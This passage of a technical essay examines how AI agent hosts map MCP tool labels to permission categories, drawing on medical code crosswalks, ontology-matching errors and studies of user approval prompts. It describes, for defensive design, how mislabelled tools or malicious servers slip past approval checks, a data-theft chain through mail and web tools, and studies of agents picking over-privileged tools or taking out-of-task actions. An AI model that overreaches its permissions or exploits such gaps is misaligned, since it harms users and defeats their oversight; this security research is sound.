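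The extra detail comes from the patient's record or the coder, and the map only specifies which fact is needed. A host could treat a read-only label the same way, with a rule that chooses between "reading public data" and "reading private data" based on which account the tool is connected to.

### Where the comparison with permissions breaks down

The logic of the mappings applies to agent tools, but the error rates do not. The 36% and 55% describe particular codes in particular files, so a host's developer cannot use them to estimate how many permission gaps a set of labels will cause. The medical systems have long, published lists of codes that officials revise on a schedule. The four MCP hints allow only ten distinct classes, which one person could review in an afternoon. Finding out what tens of thousands of tools do is harder, and their developers can change them at any time.

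Errors in health statistics can cancel out. If a crosswalk wrongly removes some patients from a group and wrongly adds about as many others, the total barely changes, and a health agency may need only the total. Permission errors don't offset each other. If an agent reads a user's private mail without asking, a needless prompt before a weather lookup doesn't make up for it. Evidence that averages changed little in the transition is therefore weak reassurance for a permission system, and the large changes in single categories, such as clotting disorders and dementia, are more relevant.

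Researchers can also repeat a calculation. Hirai and colleagues corrected the list of codes years after the deliveries, and the misleading fall disappeared. The patient's record usually still exists, so the coding can be checked against it. In one review that Kusnoor and colleagues cite, consultants checked Maryland hospital records from the first nine months after the switch and recommended coding changes in 16% of cases. By contrast, a host has to decide before the tool runs. Improving the crosswalk later will prevent similar errors, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

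Medical coders usually try to describe a case correctly, whereas a malicious server's author may choose whichever label avoids a prompt. The contrast is not absolute, because hospitals also have reputations and income at stake. In UIC Today's *New ICD-10 coding system may cloud hospital safety*, Andrew Boyd says a hospital can improve its apparent safety record by choosing among new codes that are all technically accurate, though the article adds that this may not be deliberate. Similarly, a server author who knows that a host skips prompts for closed-world tools can choose a defensible meaning of "closed world" that covers their tool.

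## Errors in matching one ontology to another

Medical crosswalks mostly link entries in code lists, and finding a bad link usually takes someone who knows what both codes mean. An ontology also contains logical relations between its terms, such as "every appraisal wellbore is a wellbore". Software that matches two ontologies can therefore compute what follows from a match and sometimes detect an error without human help. Permission categories have the same kind of structure if some include others. For example, "manage files" may include "delete files".

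### Same, broader, narrower or related

A useful match between two terms specifies whether they cover exactly the same things, one is broader than the other, or they are related without either including the other. For permissions, the most important error is recording "same as" when "broader than" is true. The approximate flag in the medical mappings indicates that two codes differ in meaning, but not which is broader.

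Mappings are often simple two-column files that don't record how the terms are related, according to the 2021 preprint of *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes a common format, a table with one match per row. Each row names a subject, a relation and an object, and can also record who or what made the match, the justification for it and a confidence between 0 and 1. In a sample row from *OxO2* (2025), which describes a browser for such mappings, the relation "exact match" links an entry in the Disease Ontology to one in the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus.

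A permission crosswalk in this format might contain the following rows. The relation describes the object, so "broader" means the object covers more than the subject.

| Subject (label) | Relation | Object (permission category) | Justification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Exact | Delete files | A person compared the definitions | 0.95 |
| Edit | Broader | Manage files | A person compared the definitions | 0.90 |
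| Read-only | Narrower | Read public data | A person compared the definitions | 0.90 |
| Open-world | Related | Share outside the company | Software found similar wording | 0.40 |

With this information, a host could refuse to act on matches based only on similar wording. However, the confidence estimates whether the match is correct and doesn't measure how much harm a wrong match would cause.

The relation also determines what software may infer from several matches. *OxO2* applies "chain rules" that derive new matches from existing ones. If A is the same as B, and C is broader than B, then C is broader than A. But if C is broader than both A and B, nothing follows about how A and B are related. A two-column file doesn't record the relation, so software that reads every row as "same as" will merge A with B.

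### When a match changes the original vocabulary

Suppose a set of labels has the separate terms "edit" and "delete", and neither includes the other. The permission system has a "manage files" category, which includes "delete files". The host's developer records "edit" as equivalent to "manage files", and "delete" as equivalent to "delete files".

Together, these two matches make deletion a kind of editing, which the developer didn't intend. Every deletion falls under "delete files", which falls under "manage files", which now equals "edit". If the user lets the agent edit files without asking, and a permission covers everything its category includes, the agent can also delete files without asking.

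The conservativity principle is meant to prevent this. *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2011) defines it as the principle that matches should not introduce new relations between the terms of either original ontology. The relation "delete is a kind of edit" is new to the set of labels, so at least one of the two matches is suspect.

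The developer can solve the problem by recording "manage files" as broader than "edit". Permission to manage files then still covers both editing and deletion, but permission to edit covers only editing. The host also has to follow the direction of this relation. If it treats "manage files" as the closest available permission and grants it whenever the user allows editing, the agent can delete files again.

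The damage from the original error depends on the other rules. A host that applies the strictest matching rule, as Yan's permission system does, would still block the deletion if the user had separately forbidden it. But if the user had allowed editing and assumed that the host would ask about everything else, the deletion would go ahead without a prompt.

*Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings*, by Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini, describes a matching error from the oil and gas industry. One ontology came from a company database, and staff used the other to write queries. The database ontology listed appraisal wellbores and exploration wellbores as separate kinds, but the query ontology treated appraisal wellbores as a kind of exploration wellbore. When matching software equated the corresponding terms, every appraisal wellbore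 in the database was also classified as an exploration wellbore.

The software also wrongly classified exploration wellbores as a kind of exploration well, although in the database ontology a wellbore belongs to a well. A query for wells would therefore also return exploration wellbores. This match used "kind of" rather than the stronger "same as", so choosing a weaker relation doesn't guarantee that a match is correct.

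Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues test for conservativity by looking for two terms in one ontology that both match the same term in the other. This test would not detect the problem in the file example, because "edit" and "delete" match different permission categories and the problem arises only through the permission system's hierarchy. Solimando and colleagues' test would detect it, because they combine both ontologies with the matches before looking for new inclusions.

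The definition of a violation has two exceptions that would be risky for permissions. First, a new inclusion isn't a violation if the reverse inclusion already existed. If "read" includes "read public data" and a bad match makes the two equal, permission to read public data then covers all reading, but this doesn't count as a violation. Second, a new inclusion isn't a violation if the two terms already share a narrower term. If "overwrite" is a kind of both "edit" and "delete", a match could make "delete" a kind of "edit" without counting as a violation. These exceptions reduce false alarms in large ontologies, but a permission system has few enough categories for a person to review every new inclusion.

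The 2014 method adds a rule that two terms exclude each other unless one of the two exceptions applies. A bad match then produces a contradiction, and existing repair software can remove matches until the contradiction disappears. *Minimizing conservativity violations in ontology alignments* (2017), by Solimando and colleagues, develops the approach further and tests it on public matching benchmarks.

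### Contradictions and repairs in medical vocabularies

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues tested matches from the UMLS Metathesaurus, a large collection that experts had already checked. The Metathesaurus, from the US National Library of Medicine, links more than a hundred medical vocabularies and gives the same identifier to terms classed as synonyms. The researchers took three of these vocabularies from the 2009 release: SNOMED CT, an anatomy ontology (FMA) and the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI). They turned each shared identifier into a logical statement that the terms were equivalent, then used reasoning software to find terms that couldn't apply to anything without a contradiction.

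Each vocabulary had no impossible terms by itself. Combining them produced thousands.

| Vocabularies | Matches | Impossible terms | Matches removed by repair | Impossible terms after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMA and NCI | 3,024 | 5,015 | 570 (19%) | 2 |
| FMA and SNOMED CT | 9,072 | 16,764 | 4,077 (45%) | 44 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI | 19,622 | 76,025 | 13,358 (68%) | 0 |

(The paper gives the last percentage as 63%, but its counts work out to 68%.) Impossible terms outnumber matches because a contradiction in one term spreads to every term below it in the hierarchy.

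One of the contradictions concerns lymphokines, a group of signaling molecules. FMA classifies them as proteins. The Metathesaurus equates them with NCI's "therapeutic lymphokine", which NCI classifies as a drug, and in NCI no drug can be a protein, so after the match nothing can be a lymphokine. Recording NCI's term as narrower than FMA's would solve the problem for lymphokines in general, but therapeutic lymphokines would remain impossible because they would still be proteins under FMA and drugs under NCI.

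Some contradictions arise even when every match is right. FMA and NCI both have terms for the lung, the chest cavity and the membrane that covers the lung, and these terms are matched as intended. But the two vocabularies' descriptions of where the membrane is can't both be true. *Towards semantic interoperability* reports a similar problem in nine biomedical ontologies from the OBO Foundry, a collection whose members are supposed to work together. Combining the nine made 636 of 207,105 classes impossible, 565 of them in the Gene Ontology.

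To repair the matches, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues first estimated a confidence for each conflicting match. A match between A and B is more credible if the terms near A mostly match the terms near B. Their software then removed at least one match from every conflict, keeping the total confidence of the removed matches as low as possible. For example, the Metathesaurus matched both "arm" and "upper extremity" in NCI to both "arm" and "upper limb" in FMA. The repair kept the matches between "arm" and "arm" and between "upper extremity" and "upper limb", and removed the other two.

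A repair can also remove a correct match. In the lymphokine example, dropping the match between "protein" and "protein" would resolve the contradiction just as well as dropping the faulty match. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues call their procedure "rather aggressive" and left expert review for later, so the table doesn't show how many of the removed matches were wrong.

An automatic repair of the file example could make this mistake without anyone noticing. The new inclusion depends on both matches, so removing either one eliminates it. If the software removes the correct match, between "delete" and "delete files", then "edit" no longer includes "delete" in the set of labels, and the conservativity test passes. But "edit" still equals "manage files", which still includes "delete files" in the permission system. The permission gap remains, and the host has also lost the link it needed to recognize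 tools labeled "delete".

Removing contradictions also doesn't restore conservativity. After the researchers repaired all inconsistencies between FMA and SNOMED CT, the matches still created 973 new inclusions among FMA terms and 586 among SNOMED CT terms, some of which may be correct. Such a repair would also leave "delete is a kind of edit" in place, unless someone had explicitly declared that no action can be both a delete and an edit.

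### Linking systems with different permissions

Gong and Qian (1993) had described a similar principle in computer security long before, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, which studied what happens when administrators link systems that each have their own access rules. They proposed that any access one system permits internally must remain permitted after the link (the principle of autonomy), and that any access a system denies internally must remain denied (the principle of security). The principle of security is close to conservativity, with "can access" in place of "is a kind of".

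In their example, a company buys a research organization. In the research organization, Alice supervises Bob and can read his files, but he can't read hers. In the company, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and can read his files. After the merger, the administrators let Charles read Alice's project papers and let Bob into Diana's file cabinet. Bob can now reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, although his own organization forbids it.

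An administrator who checks the new links only one at a time will miss this, because neither link is a violation on its own. Gong and Qian's test traces every indirect path through the combined system and looks for any that a member system forbids between its own users. The number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of users and files, so a computer can run the test on fairly large systems.

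Choosing which links to give up is much harder. Gong and Qian prove that finding the largest secure set of links is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. There may also be no single best set, since two links can each be safe alone but unsafe together. A simpler procedure adds links one at a time and rejects any that would cause a violation. The result is secure, but it depends on the order in which links are added, and an early link may rule out two others that would have been more useful.

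Administrators can also build a secure network by securely linking a few systems and then adding more, much as people connect an agent to one MCP server after another. However, Gong and Qian's model assumes fixed permissions, whereas an MCP server can change its tools after the user connects it, so an earlier check may no longer apply. The data theft described earlier, which combined `search_emails` and `fetch_page`, follows the same logic as Bob's path to Alice.

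Many organizations assign permissions through roles, and linking their systems requires mapping one organization's roles to another's. Suppose company A maps its "editor" role to company B's "manager" because B has no closer equivalent. The editor then gains all of a manager's other permissions at B, such as deleting files. If B's managers are mapped to administrators at A, the editor can also go through B to gain administrator rights at A, which A never gave editors directly. This can happen even if the people who set up each half of the mapping considered their own half reasonable.

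### How well matching software performs

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching systems on shared test data since 2004. Twenty systems took part in 2025 (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, 2025). The organizers compare each system's output with a reference list of correct matches. The main measures are precision, the share of a system's matches that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct matches that it finds.

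Matcha, the highest-scoring system on the anatomy test, matched human anatomy to mouse anatomy with a precision of 0.951 and a recall of 0.931. Many of these matches are easy, since a program that links only terms with the same name reached a recall of 0.622. Without the identically named terms, Matcha's recall fell to 0.82. Its matches also contained logical contradictions, while four lower-scoring systems produced none.

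Another test covers seven ontologies about organizing conferences, which the systems match in 21 pairs. The test's organizers measure precision and recall, and also count contradictions and conservativity violations.

| System | Precision | Recall | Conservativity violations | Consistency violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 111 | 107 |
| LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 21 | 0 |
| Matcha | 0.77 | 0.53 | 90 | 115 |
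| Agent-OM | 0.64 | 0.59 | 101 | 136 |
| MDMapper | 0.69 | 0.50 | 81 | 39 |
| LogMapLt | 0.68 | 0.47 | 97 | 18 |
| LSMatch | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2 | 0 |

LogMap and Matcha have almost the same precision and recall, but Matcha's matches cause more than four times as many conservativity violations, which those scores don't show. LSMatch has the fewest violations, partly because it finds the fewest correct matches and doesn't try to match properties, such as "has author".

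OAEI (2025) warns that a conservativity violation isn't always an error, because the new inclusion may be true even though the original ontology didn't contain it. One of the most frequent violations makes every invited speaker a conference participant, which is sensible. Another wrongly makes a record of attendance a kind of city. A conservativity check can find both, but someone has to decide which to accept.

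Help from a person can make the matches worse if that person is wrong too often. In the interactive version of the conference test, a system can ask a simulated user whether a match is correct. ALIN's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.665 without help to 0.79 with a user who was always right. With a user who answered 20% of the questions wrongly, it was 0.635, below its score without help. LogMap asked fewer than half as many questions and lost much less from wrong answers.

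Most of these tests cover only equivalence. In 2025 OAEI added a "Beyond Equivalence" track, in which systems must also identify broader, narrower, overlapping and mutually exclusive terms. The reference data for two product classification standards, GPC and UNSPSC, list 19,620 relations. Only 255 (1.3%) are equivalences, 1,627 link a broader term to a narrower one, and the rest are overlaps. Between two other standards, ETIM and eClass, 64% of the relations are equivalences. The risk of assuming that matched terms mean the same thing therefore varies greatly with how similar the two classifications are.

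The track continues in the 2026 campaign, according to OAEI (2026). A new track on defence, intelligence and security ontologies provides reference matches for six pairs before and after logical repair, so researchers can see whether a system's score depends on the repair. In a second task, OAEI lets systems answer that none of the candidates fits. That option matters for permissions because software that must always choose a category will assign one even to a tool whose effect the policy doesn't cover.

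### Too high or too low in the hierarchy

Language models can match terms by meaning even when the names have little in common, but they make errors of their own. In *OAEI-LLM*, Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2024) designed a dataset that records these errors by type. They call an error "align-up" if the model chooses a broader term than the reference does, and "align-down" if it chooses a narrower one. The other wrong matches are either to an irrelevant term or "disputed", meaning the term is relevant and the reference itself might be wrong.

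In one example, the reference matches "Chairman" in one conference ontology to "Chair" in another. Claude 3 Sonnet found no match, while Llama 3 8B matched "Chair" to "ConferenceChair", a match the dataset classifies as disputed. Both models date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones, so the example is better for illustrating the categories than for estimating today's error rate.

A follow-up by Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025), *OAEI-LLM-T*, covers the errors of ten models on seven OAEI datasets. In the original design, another language model decides whether a wrong match is too high, too low or irrelevant, and the researchers note that its judgments may vary with the model used. They also allow each term only one match, but a tool with several effects, such as `forward_email`, would need more than one.

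For a permission system, errors in either direction can open a gap.

| Error | Example | Policy that turns it into a permission gap |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | The host files a deletion tool under "manage files" | Allow managing files, but ask before deleting them |
| Too low | The host files a tool that runs any database query under "read database" | Allow reading the database, but ask before changing it |

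With the opposite policies, the same errors would cause needless prompts. So a developer who uses a language model to assign categories, as Yan did, can't make the assignments safe just by telling the model to prefer broad or narrow categories.

### What precision and recall leave out

Matcha's scores on the anatomy test correspond to about 73 wrong matches and about 105 missing ones. That may be a good result for a researcher combining two anatomy databases. But precision and recall weight every match equally, so they don't show whether the errors are in important terms.

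Suppose two programs each assign 500 tools to permission categories, and five of the tools delete files or make payments. Program A gets only those five wrong, classifying them as reading public data, which the policy allows. Its precision and recall are both 99%. Program B gets 25 tools wrong, but it only confuses reading public data with creating folders. The policy allows both, so these errors don't change what the agent may do, though the program scores only 95%. A developer who picked the program with the higher score would let the agent delete files and make payments without asking.

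OAEI also reports versions of the F-measure that give more weight to precision or to recall. These help if wrong matches are generally worse than missing ones, or the reverse, but they still count a wrong match for a payment tool the same as any other wrong match. As with missing labels, how serious a missing match is depends on whether the host asks for approval before running the tool.

A score can also ignore the relation a system reports between two terms. In OAEI's test on relationships between drugs, genes and symptoms, the fine-grained setting counts a match as correct only if the relation is right, but the coarse-grained setting accepts any relation between the right pair of terms. A system that recorded "same as" for every broader term would therefore lose no points in the coarse-grained setting. In the anatomy test, the organizers remove everything except equivalences before scoring,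 so a system gets no credit for correctly reporting that one term is broader than another.

Confidence values could help a developer decide which matches to check first, but many systems don't provide useful ones. In the 2025 conference test, five of the seven systems gave every match a confidence of 1.0, including the wrong ones. For one version of the reference list, OAEI had a group of people vote on each match, and some matches that experts had recorded as certain received almost no support. A developer who sorts a crosswalk by confidence may therefore never reach the entry that equates "edit" with "manage files".

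## What to do when one label fits several permissions

When a label such as "read-only" could stand for several permission categories, the host has five main options. They differ mostly in whether they add information the label lacks.

| Response | Information it adds | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the strictest candidate | None | Needless prompts and refusals | The label is false, or the list of candidates is incomplete |
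| Ask the user | What the user wants in this case | The user's attention | The user approves too readily |
| Use finer labels | What the server's author knows about the tool | Labeling work and agreement on definitions | The label is false, or the effect varies from call to call |
| Decide on the call or the task | The arguments, or the user's request | Detailed rules or a trained classifier | The arguments don't reveal the effect, or the agent lacks a permission it needs |
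| Set hard limits | None | Setup work and lost functions | The unwanted action lies inside the limit |

### Taking the strictest candidate

The host can look up every category that a label might stand for and apply the strictest of the resulting decisions. This leaves no permission gaps if the labels are accurate and the list of candidate categories is complete. However, it causes needless prompts, as the most cautious rule does in the ten-tool example. If the policy forbids one of the candidates, the host also blocks harmless calls.

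*When Neither Side Confirms* estimates the effect of a milder rule, under which hosts prompt for every tool unless a label declares it read-only or non-destructive, so unlabeled tools would trigger a prompt. The table compares this rule with two other changes for the study's 25 applications. Each figure is a share of tool-application pairs. The harmless tools are those that a search program flagged as possibly destructive but coders judged not to be.

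| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses to run a destructive tool | User has to approve a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (current defaults) | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Hosts relay every question a server asks | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Hosts prompt unless the label declares the tool safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse unless a person has approved | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

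Having hosts relay servers' questions to the user changes little because so few servers ask any. Having servers refuse when they can't get an answer closes the gap, but it makes most of the tools unusable because many hosts can't relay the question. Across all 41 hosts, 14.4% of pairs would end in a refusal even though the user had agreed when the host prompted them, because the server can't detect that approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* proposes that hosts declare whether they obtain human approval, so that servers can take it into account.

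The 5.4% that remains under the prompting rule are destructive tools that are labeled read-only or non-destructive and whose servers don't prompt the user either. These labels may be false, or they may be accurate under MCP's own definition of "destructive", which differs from the study's. The study doesn't separate the two cases, so we can't tell how many of these gaps accurate labeling would close and how many would need a finer label. A host could catch the tools labeled non-destructive, whether or not the label is accurate, by prompting for every tool not labeled read-only, but this would interrupt the user more often.

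The true remainder is probably larger. When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the sampled repositories, they found that their search program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Including an estimate for these missed tools raises the remainder to at least 10.6% across all hosts. The search program also mostly skipped tools with names that start with words such as "get" or "list", so the 82.6% figure describes tools that look risky and is little help in estimating how often an agent's everyday lookups would trigger a prompt.

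The rule also exempts read-only tools such as `search_emails`, so a host that must protect private mail would need the stricter version, which prompts before every lookup.

### Asking the user

A prompt can take into account what the user wants at that moment, which no label contains, but it works only if people refuse the actions they don't want. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, while the other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

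Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model had already allowed eight actions and left ten for participants to decide, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. Participants in the third group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five of the required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

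| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Out-of-task actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, which left most decisions for later. Participants then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-task actions that came up. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from the model-review group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved compared with approving each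 action wasn't reliable either.

Private data is the clearest case. No task required access to private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked two unwanted actions without interfering with any task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Of these 23, 15 then let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. These approvals are not permission gaps, because the policy required a prompt and the prompt appeared. A host can close every gap by prompting the user and still let the agent do most of what the gaps would have allowed.

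Some approvals were probably sensible, because a request can be "out of task" without being harmful. For example, all 31 people who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight agreed to it, although nobody had asked for the call. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

The 66.8% also has a selection problem, because people who set "never" for a category didn't see prompts for it, and they might have been the most likely to refuse. Counting all 245 out-of-task actions in the third group avoids this problem. Of these, 148 (60.4%) ran, which is still well above the shares in the other two groups. Yan also recruited more people for the third group after the initial random assignment, but the initial sample alone gives a similar difference of 25.0 points.

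The experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more, because the three designs differ in several ways. Four broad categories may have led people to choose "ask" because no single answer suited everything in a category. The experiment also didn't cover months of use, in which prompts might become routine.

Yan suggests using repeated answers to propose narrower rules. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the host could offer to allow those messages and continue to ask about everyone else. This preserves the information gained from the prompts. The risk is that a rule generalizes too far. Yan cites tests of Janus, a system that turns one decision into a broader rule. In those tests, which used simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one.

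### Adding finer labels

The server's author often knows the detail that the host lacks and could pass it on with a finer label. Changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). In March 2026, the MCP project listed five that would add labels or something similar.

| Proposal | Subject | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity | Draft |
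| SEP-1984 | Governance and user experience | Draft |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal |

SEP-1913, a joint proposal from GitHub and OpenAI, comes closest to making the missing distinction between reading public data and reading private data. A summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* lists fields for sensitive data, private data, signs of malicious activity and the source of the data. A server would attach these fields to the results of a call, or to each search result separately if necessary, and they would stay with the data as the session continues. kapil8811 submitted trial code for the proposal in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The code lets servers distinguish health, personal, financial and credential data and declare where data come from and go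 to.

Labels on results suit a mailbox search, because the same tool may return a newsletter or a medical letter. These labels arrive after the server has read the data, which is too late for a policy that forbids the read itself. But the host receives the result before the model does, so it could hold back a private letter until the user agrees. The labels could also trigger the stricter session checks described earlier.

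These fields are still proposals. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Tool Annotations Charter* listed SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts in April, and left open whether MCP should have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary. None of the five proposals appears in MCP's index of accepted and finished proposals, whose newest entry dates from October 2026. According to MCP's roadmap, older proposals remain valid under the new release process, but each needs a sponsor and a place in the queue before its next formal review. Host developers therefore can't yet rely on a standard label for private data.

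MCP's maintainers have published five tentative questions for judging a new label. One is whether a host would behave differently because of the label, and a label for private data passes that test, as explained earlier. The other four help identify where the label would be useful and where it wouldn't.

| Question | Answer for a "reads private data" label |
|---|---|
| Is it useful without trust in the server? | Partly |
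| Could a custom field do the job? | Only if one organization runs both the server and the host |
| Does it help with combinations of tools? | Yes, together with a label for tools that can send data out |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint, so it can't guarantee that unlabeled tools leave private data alone |

New labels can make a host more cautious with any server, but they can reduce prompts only for trusted servers. If an unknown server labels a tool as reading private data, the host can safely accept the label, because a false one would only cause an unnecessary prompt. If the server labels the tool as not reading private data, the host would need a reason to trust the server before dropping the prompt.

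### Showing labels to the model

A host could also pass risk labels to the model, hoping it will pick a less powerful tool. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models and 544 simulated tasks. A model could complete each task with any of six tools, three of them ordinary and three more powerful. To change an employee's manager, for example, it could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

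The researchers added a note to each tool's description giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Separately, they tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry at the same level after a failure. The notes improved Qwen3.5-397B more than any other model.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
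|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With the notes alone, the model tried more ordinary tools first but usually still ended up using a powerful one. Most of the other models that often chose powerful tools also delayed using them, while Kimi K2.5 avoided them somewhat more often. Notes about response time, in the same format, didn't reduce the early use of powerful tools, so the content of the privilege notes mattered. Combining the notes and the instruction usually worked best, although GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks without a powerful tool when they received only the instruction.

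A smaller test on 100 tasks shows that the choice of scale matters. When the note gave only the class, early use of powerful tools fell by 13 points on one small Qwen model and didn't fall on a larger one. When the note gave a low, medium or high cost instead, early use fell by 16 points on the small model and 23 on the larger one. Both scales have three levels, so the number of levels can't explain the difference. These estimates are uncertain by about 9 points either way.

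MCP's hints would probably help less than the notes did. In every task in the experiment, the costs perfectly separated ordinary tools from powerful ones. MCP's definition of "destructive" covers both a tool that changes one employee's manager through the personnel system and a tool that overwrites the same field in the database, so that hint would not distinguish them. The models also responded to notes in which 30% of the costs were random, which suggests that they would follow a wrong label too. The notes affect only which tool the model picks, so the host still needs a rule for the call that follows. Parkinson and colleagues regard the notes as an addition to enforcement. None of the eight models tested is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

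### Deciding on the call or the task

Once the model has filled in the arguments, the host has information that no label on the tool could include in advance, such as whether a call to `api_request` will read or delete. The host can use this information to choose between permissions, much as some medical maps use the patient's sex to choose between codes.

Yan describes several systems that allow more than one decision per label. Progent generates rules about tools and their arguments, so a rule could, for example, allow payments to the electricity company up to a fixed amount. Conleash lets the host reuse an earlier approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. AgentBound applies a list of permissions, similar to an app's manifest, to a whole server. It can restrict what the server can access, but that is a different task from distinguishing a wanted payment from an unwanted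 one.

Rules about arguments take work to write because each tool has different arguments. They also help only when the arguments reveal the call's effect. A search for "invoice" may return a shop's advertisement or a hospital bill, and the host can't determine which from the search term. MCP's SEP-1862 would let the host request labels for a particular call from the server before the call runs. The server can base those labels on how it will interpret the arguments, but the host would still have to trust them.

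The user's request can also help determine which permissions to grant. If the user asks only for a summary of open issues, the agent doesn't need permission to send email, whatever the labels on the mail tools. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the agent will need. The agent receives only those, and only if its department's role also allows them. The data were 600 task descriptions from one invented company, with 100 reserved for testing.

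Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31 points. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the points that an agent with every permission would have, and adding the task predictions raised this to 84.4%. Removing permissions that a task needs also raises this percentage, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Of the test tasks, 23% lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this kind of error below 10% for the predictions and reach a precision of at least 0.90, but no version met both conditions.

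With comparable settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model. But it granted an unneeded one in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. Either model could also grant too much if an attacker altered the task description.

The permission `database_read` was also too coarse, covering both routine and confidential records. It alone accounted for 34% of the risk points that the small model granted unnecessarily. Noyan recommends splitting the permission by data sensitivity and argues that a better classifier wouldn't fix the problem. In another experiment, replacing the model's decision about external email with a fixed list of allowed cases reduced the share of tasks that lost a needed permission from 21% to 18%.

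Noyan also tried rules against risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. When the rules applied to everything a department's role allows, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks. Only one of those tasks would have used both permissions in the pair. A host that blocks an agent only when it tries to use the second permission could avoid most of those refusals, though Noyan didn't test this.

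### Setting limits that need no label

Some limits apply regardless of a tool's label. If the mail server's credential allows reading but not deleting, `delete_email` fails even if its author labeled it read-only. If a network rule lets the agent reach only the mail service and an airline, `fetch_page` can't send an account number to an attacker's website. A sandbox can restrict a local server to files in one folder. According to *When Neither Side Confirms*, VS Code skips its usual approval prompt for sandboxed servers.

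Such limits work well when a permission category matches a technical boundary. Deleting mail can require a separate credential, but a credential for reading the mailbox usually covers both newsletters and medical letters, like the broad OAuth scopes described earlier. A network rule that permits the mail service also permits the agent to email private data to a stranger. A sandbox on the user's computer cannot control what a remote server does with access the user has already granted. Inside the boundary, the host still has to distinguish one action from another by using labels or arguments, or by asking the user.

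*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) argues that agent developers should borrow more from operating systems, which have long had to run untrusted programs. It compares the model to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel, which enforces the rules. Written safety instructions don't count as enforcement, because only the model applies them and later text can override them.

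They examined four widely used personal agents that run on the user's own systems: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Security is a main goal of IronClaw, and NemoClaw wraps an existing agent in a restricted environment. Several protections across the four failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's context and enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An operating system would normally separate file access control from input processing, so a program that mishandles its input can't also decide which files it may open.

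Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques can reduce many of these weaknesses, but running such agents securely requires careful configuration and detailed knowledge of the system. Someone who only wants help organizing their email is unlikely to have that knowledge, so much of the protection depends on the limits the agent's developers set by default.

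## Audits that check the crosswalk itself

A host's default crosswalk is usually short enough for its developers to check in full before any user connects a server. Five audits use the two vocabularies and the table that links them. Some also need the user's policy or a rating of harms, but none requires examining a tool.

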